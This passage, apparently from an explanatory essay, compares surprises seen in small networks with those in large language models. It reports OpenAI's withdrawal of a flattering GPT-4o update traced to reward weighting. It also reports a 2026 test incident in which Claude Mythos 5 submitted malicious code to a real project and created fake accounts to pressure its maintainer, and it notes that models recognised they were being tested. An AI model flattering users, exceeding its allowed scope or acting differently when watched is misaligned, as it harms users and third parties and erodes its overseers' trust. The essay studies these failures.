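Domingues and colleagues argue that the explanations have not been properly tested against each other, because each is based on different models, data and training settings. Most studies also use few questions and have another language model grade the answers, so the rates change with the grader and the cut-off. To make results comparable, they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Control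 models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers showed almost no effect.

Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways. This makes a single cause less likely, or at least means one cause can have very different results. However, each model had only one training run per dataset, and random seeds can change the outcome considerably in small transformers, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

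### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company also found that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew a sycophantic model update. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

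OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how a small change in the weighting can reverse what training rewards.

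| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 8 | 7 |
| User approval | 5 | 9 |
| Total reward, with 10% weight on approval | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Total reward, with 30% weight on approval | 7.1 | 7.6 |

This resembles a shortcut in a medical classifier. User approval often accompanies a good answer, as a chest drain often accompanies a collapsed lung, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. But OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the combination may be the cause.

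The update passed its tests for a similar reason. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, measured their ratings, preferences and usage, and found that they liked it. Since the training had rewarded user approval, a test based on user approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, just as a test at the same hospital won't reveal a shortcut that depends on that hospital's equipment. The company's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

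### The July 2026 test incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a more serious surprise during a security test. Its staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The models had access to the open internet, with some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

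In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported in October that no harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation without internet access. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But in separate runs, when it resumed the task from the same edited summary, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

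Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 8% or fewer. Newer Anthropic models rarely or never did, but they also recognised more often that the scenario was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

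They suspect that alignment training generalises less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they had no access to details of the training. Mythos 5 could produce the right judgement when asked, but it behaved differently when given the task. No small classifier is known to behave like this. The closest parallel is information that a probe can recover from a network but that the network does not use. However, a classifier gives one answer to each input and has no long task or instructions to disregard.

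### The surprises compared

| Surprise | Does it occur in large or deployed models? | Is the cause the same? | Where did people see it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts in medical images | Likely in deployed devices, but rarely measured | Unknown | Narrow networks |
| Adversarial examples | Yes | Partly known, even in classifiers | Narrow networks |
| Grokking | Perhaps in separate groups of data, in one model | Unknown | Small networks |
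| Addition with circles | Yes, in three models | Similar representation, combining step unknown | Small networks |
| Fading of in-context learning | In one model, for unseen tokens | Unknown | Small networks |
| Units that respond to unrelated things | Yes, but how many is disputed | Disputed | Image classifiers |
| Jumps created by scoring rules | Yes | Yes | Large models |
| Success that depends on the random seed | Yes, in language models of modest size | Probably similar | Small networks |
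| Subliminal learning | Yes | Apparently not | Language models, with a digit version in the same study |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | No small classifier to compare | Large models |
| Flattery after a change in rewards | Yes, in GPT-4o | Resembles a shortcut, but untested | Deployed model |
| Attacking despite calling it harmful when asked separately | Yes, in several models | No known counterpart | Large models |

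The table can't show how often surprises in small networks predict surprises in large ones. Most rows are there because someone found the effect in a small network and others then looked for it in large ones. People have looked much less in the other direction, and nobody has a complete list of the surprises that never recurred. The causes are also unknown or disputed in about half the rows, so even matching behaviour may be a coincidence.

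### The argument over early warning

The case for studying small networks is strongest when researchers use them to decide what to look for in large ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the clock method from a one-layer network and found a version of it in models roughly 30,000 times as large. They believe that understanding such algorithms can help explain models' errors. Li, Fan and Zhou drew on earlier work on grokking, which showed that a network can make progress while its loss stays flat. They argue that their measure of this hidden progress could help developers monitor training. The clearest actual warning came from adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues described in image classifiers in 2013 and which still affect today's systems.

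Experiments on small networks can also correct misleading impressions from large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this for scoring rules, and Zhao and colleagues showed it for random seeds. Both groups gave developers a reason to check their graphs before announcing a new ability, though neither group predicted one.

However, if even a few dangerous abilities are emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, experiments on small networks will miss them. Even on the same task, results from small networks may not hold for large ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark doubt that models of every size add in the same way, and Li, Fan and Zhou consider earlier grokking experiments far removed from practical training. Blank and colleagues found that conditions which allow subliminal learning in a digit-recognition network can prevent it in a language model, so a developer who relied on the small network's results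 could choose the wrong safeguard.

OpenAI holds a broader version of this view. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, it wrote that it "can't predict every issue" and that real-world use helps to reveal subtle ones. Real-world use may help to reveal changes in tone, but it is a poor way to discover that a model will attack strangers. A large model in a realistic simulation is the useful substitute for a small network when studying that kind of conduct. Even realistic simulations have limits, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the simulated runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

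The two sides disagree less if they treat a warning as a reason to run a test rather than as a forecast. The shortcuts that medical models learned gave developers good reason to expect that a model would exploit any gap between its reward and what they wanted. Those shortcuts couldn't have shown that the gap in GPT-4o would produce flattery, but OpenAI didn't need them to, because its staff had already discussed that risk. The company was also researching related problems, but it hadn't yet made a test for flattery part of its launch decision.
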